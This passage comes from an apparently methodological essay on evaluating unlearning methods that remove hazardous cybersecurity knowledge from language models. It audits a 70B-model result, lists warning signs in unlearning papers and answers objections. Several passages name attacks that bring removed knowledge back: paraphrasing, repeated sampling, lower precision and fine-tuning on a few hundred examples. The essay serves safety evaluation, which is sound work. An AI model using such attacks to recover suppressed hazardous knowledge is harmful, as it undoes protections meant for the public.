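A group that can do only about a dozen training runs should still report a curve. It could run five settings of its own method and five of the strongest existing one, then repeat its chosen setting with two new seeds. Shkabrii and colleagues report that, for WMDP's cybersecurity task on a seven-billion-parameter model, one run of PINT took 35 minutes including the tests, and one run of RMU took 23, both on two A100 processors. At those speeds, five settings of each would take just under five hours.

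The group can use attacks that require no training, such as paraphrasing, sampling several answers and storing the weights at lower precision. It can get extra points on each curve by averaging the unlearned weights with the original ones in different proportions, as long as both methods get the same number of mixtures. One general test and one adjacent test of about 400 questions are enough for a first look.

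The reduced report can leave out the bands across seeds, the attacks with further training and the additional benchmarks, and should say so. It should keep the limits, the rule for choosing a setting, the adjacent test and the scores of all the runs. These take little or no extra compute, and without them readers can't judge the rest.

### Auditing a result on a 70-billion-parameter model

Shkabrii and colleagues used PINT to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-70B. They report these averages over three seeds:

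| | Original | After PINT | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity questions | 53.0% | 27.6% | 25% |
| MMLU | 75.2% | 75.0% | 25% |

Corrected for chance, suppression is

(53.0 − 27.6)/(53.0 − 25) = 0.91

and retained capability is

(75.0 − 25)/(75.2 − 25) = 0.996.

The model went 91% of the way to the target and kept 99.6% of its general capability. Shkabrii and colleagues also give the raw numbers, the target and the spread between seeds, so readers can calculate these percentages themselves. The spread of 0.9 points on the cybersecurity questions is equivalent to about 0.03 in suppression. With 1,987 questions, sampling error adds roughly the same amount.

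The remaining 2.6 points above guessing are probably not all due to chance. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knew about 740 answers before unlearning and still knows about 70. It may instead know fewer and favour a letter that is correct slightly more often than the others. The average doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the remaining answers are trivial or dangerous.

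The retained capability is also less certain than it looks. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a fall of 0.2 points in the average could come from a fall of 11 points in computer security alone. Computer security could have fallen further if other subjects improved slightly. In the earlier RMU results, computer security fell by 20 points while the MMLU average fell by one.

Here is what else this single point leaves unknown, with the tests or runs that would supply it:

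| Unknown | What to run | New training? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether another setting gives a better trade-off | Several values of the learning rate and of λ, the weight on forgetting | Yes |
| Whether other methods do as well at this size | RMU and gradient difference, with the same number of settings | Yes |
| Whether the model can still write out the answers | The same questions without options, with a check for coherence | No |
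| Whether simple attacks bring the answers back | Paraphrases, repeated sampling and lower precision | No |
| Whether further training brings them back | Training on 20, 100 and 500 examples, with a control if one exists | Yes, for the attack |
| What happened to harmless computing knowledge | MMLU scores by subject, and held-out questions on programming and network administration | No |
| Whether the model still refuses harmful requests | A standard refusal test before and after unlearning | No |

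Four of the seven gaps need only more tests of existing models. The open-ended questions seem particularly worth asking, because PINT's answers about TOFU's fictitious authors depended heavily on its strength. At a moderate setting, it often replaced the forgotten facts with plausible inventions, though some answers were gibberish. At a strong setting, it mostly gave no answer. Multiple-choice accuracy alone can't show which of these the 70B model does. Shkabrii and colleagues list the effect on safety behaviour as an open question.

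New unlearning runs would be harder to arrange because the model and the frozen copy that PINT needs take about 280 gigabytes of memory. The paper includes full frontiers for the same questions, but only for a model a tenth the size. It doesn't list the settings used for the 70B model or explain how Shkabrii and colleagues chose them, although their public code includes configuration files.

The result is good evidence that PINT can work on a large model, which is what Shkabrii and colleagues set out to test, but it is not evidence that PINT beats other methods at this size or that the model would be safe to publish.

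### Warning signs

A reader who has only the paper can look for these signs. None proves a result wrong, but each is a reason to ask for more data.

- The paper gives one setting per method and no rule for how the authors chose it.
- The authors tuned their own method on the benchmark but ran the others at their published settings.
- The limit sits just below what the new method achieves, such as a capability floor of 87% for a method that keeps 87.4%.
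- A score far below the retrained reference counts as better forgetting, although the stated aim is to comply with a deletion request.
- Retained capability is above 1, which may mean that the model practised on the test material.
- The only evidence of suppression is multiple-choice accuracy or one wording of each question.
- The only evidence of retained capability is an average over many subjects.
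- Every attack fails against every method, including the crudest.
- An attacker with the weights does worse than one who can only ask questions.
- The authors call a method Pareto-optimal or guaranteed without naming the alternatives, attacks or questions that the claim covers.
- The lead over the next method is smaller than the spread between seeds, or the paper doesn't give the spread.

### Objections

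Most authors already try several settings before they report one, and publishing the scores of those runs requires almost no extra computing. The largest sweep so far took about 2,000 processor-hours, which is more than many groups have available. The attacks do add to the computing, especially those that train the model further, and a small group can reasonably run them only on the settings near its limit. For the largest models, it may be feasible to test only one setting, in which case the report should present the result as a single point.

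Plots can also become unreadable. Seven methods, three attackers and three capability measures give 63 curves. The main text can show only the worst-case curves for the two or three leading methods, with one panel for each capability measure, and leave the rest to an appendix and the data file.

Authors can also choose measures for both axes that make their method look good, which is a harder problem. On MUSE's news task, PINT looks good when the model is tested on whether it can repeat the articles word for word, but every method looks poor when it is tested on facts in the articles. Both measures are legitimate, and a paper could have reported only word-for-word repetition. Plotting a whole frontier doesn't prevent this. Authors can reduce the problem by naming their measures before the sweep, including the benchmark's standard ones, and saving the models' answers so that others can score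 them differently. Reviewers still have to check whether the measures fit the aim.

A frontier holds only for the attacks that somebody tried, and so does a single suppression score, though the limitation is easier to miss there. The caption should list the attacks and the date of the tests. If the authors keep the models on the frontier, someone can run a new attack on them later and redraw the curve without repeating the unlearning. For a model whose weights are already public, the new curve would come too late to prevent harm, so a developer who plans to release weights should require more suppression than the known attacks make necessary.

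Someone who has to deploy a model may want one number instead of curves, but they need one setting, which a frontier with a limit supplies. For the invented method at the start of this section, the summary could be: "Against an attacker who has the weights and 500 training examples, setting C has a suppression of 0.81 and keeps 96% of general and 86% of adjacent capability." The summary needs three numbers because someone running a medical service would weigh them differently from someone running a coding assistant. Cox, Karr and Kinney's point that such a map can't determine the decision applies here too. If the deployer insists on a single figure, the most useful one is probably the capability retained at the suppression they require, on the measure that matters most to their users.
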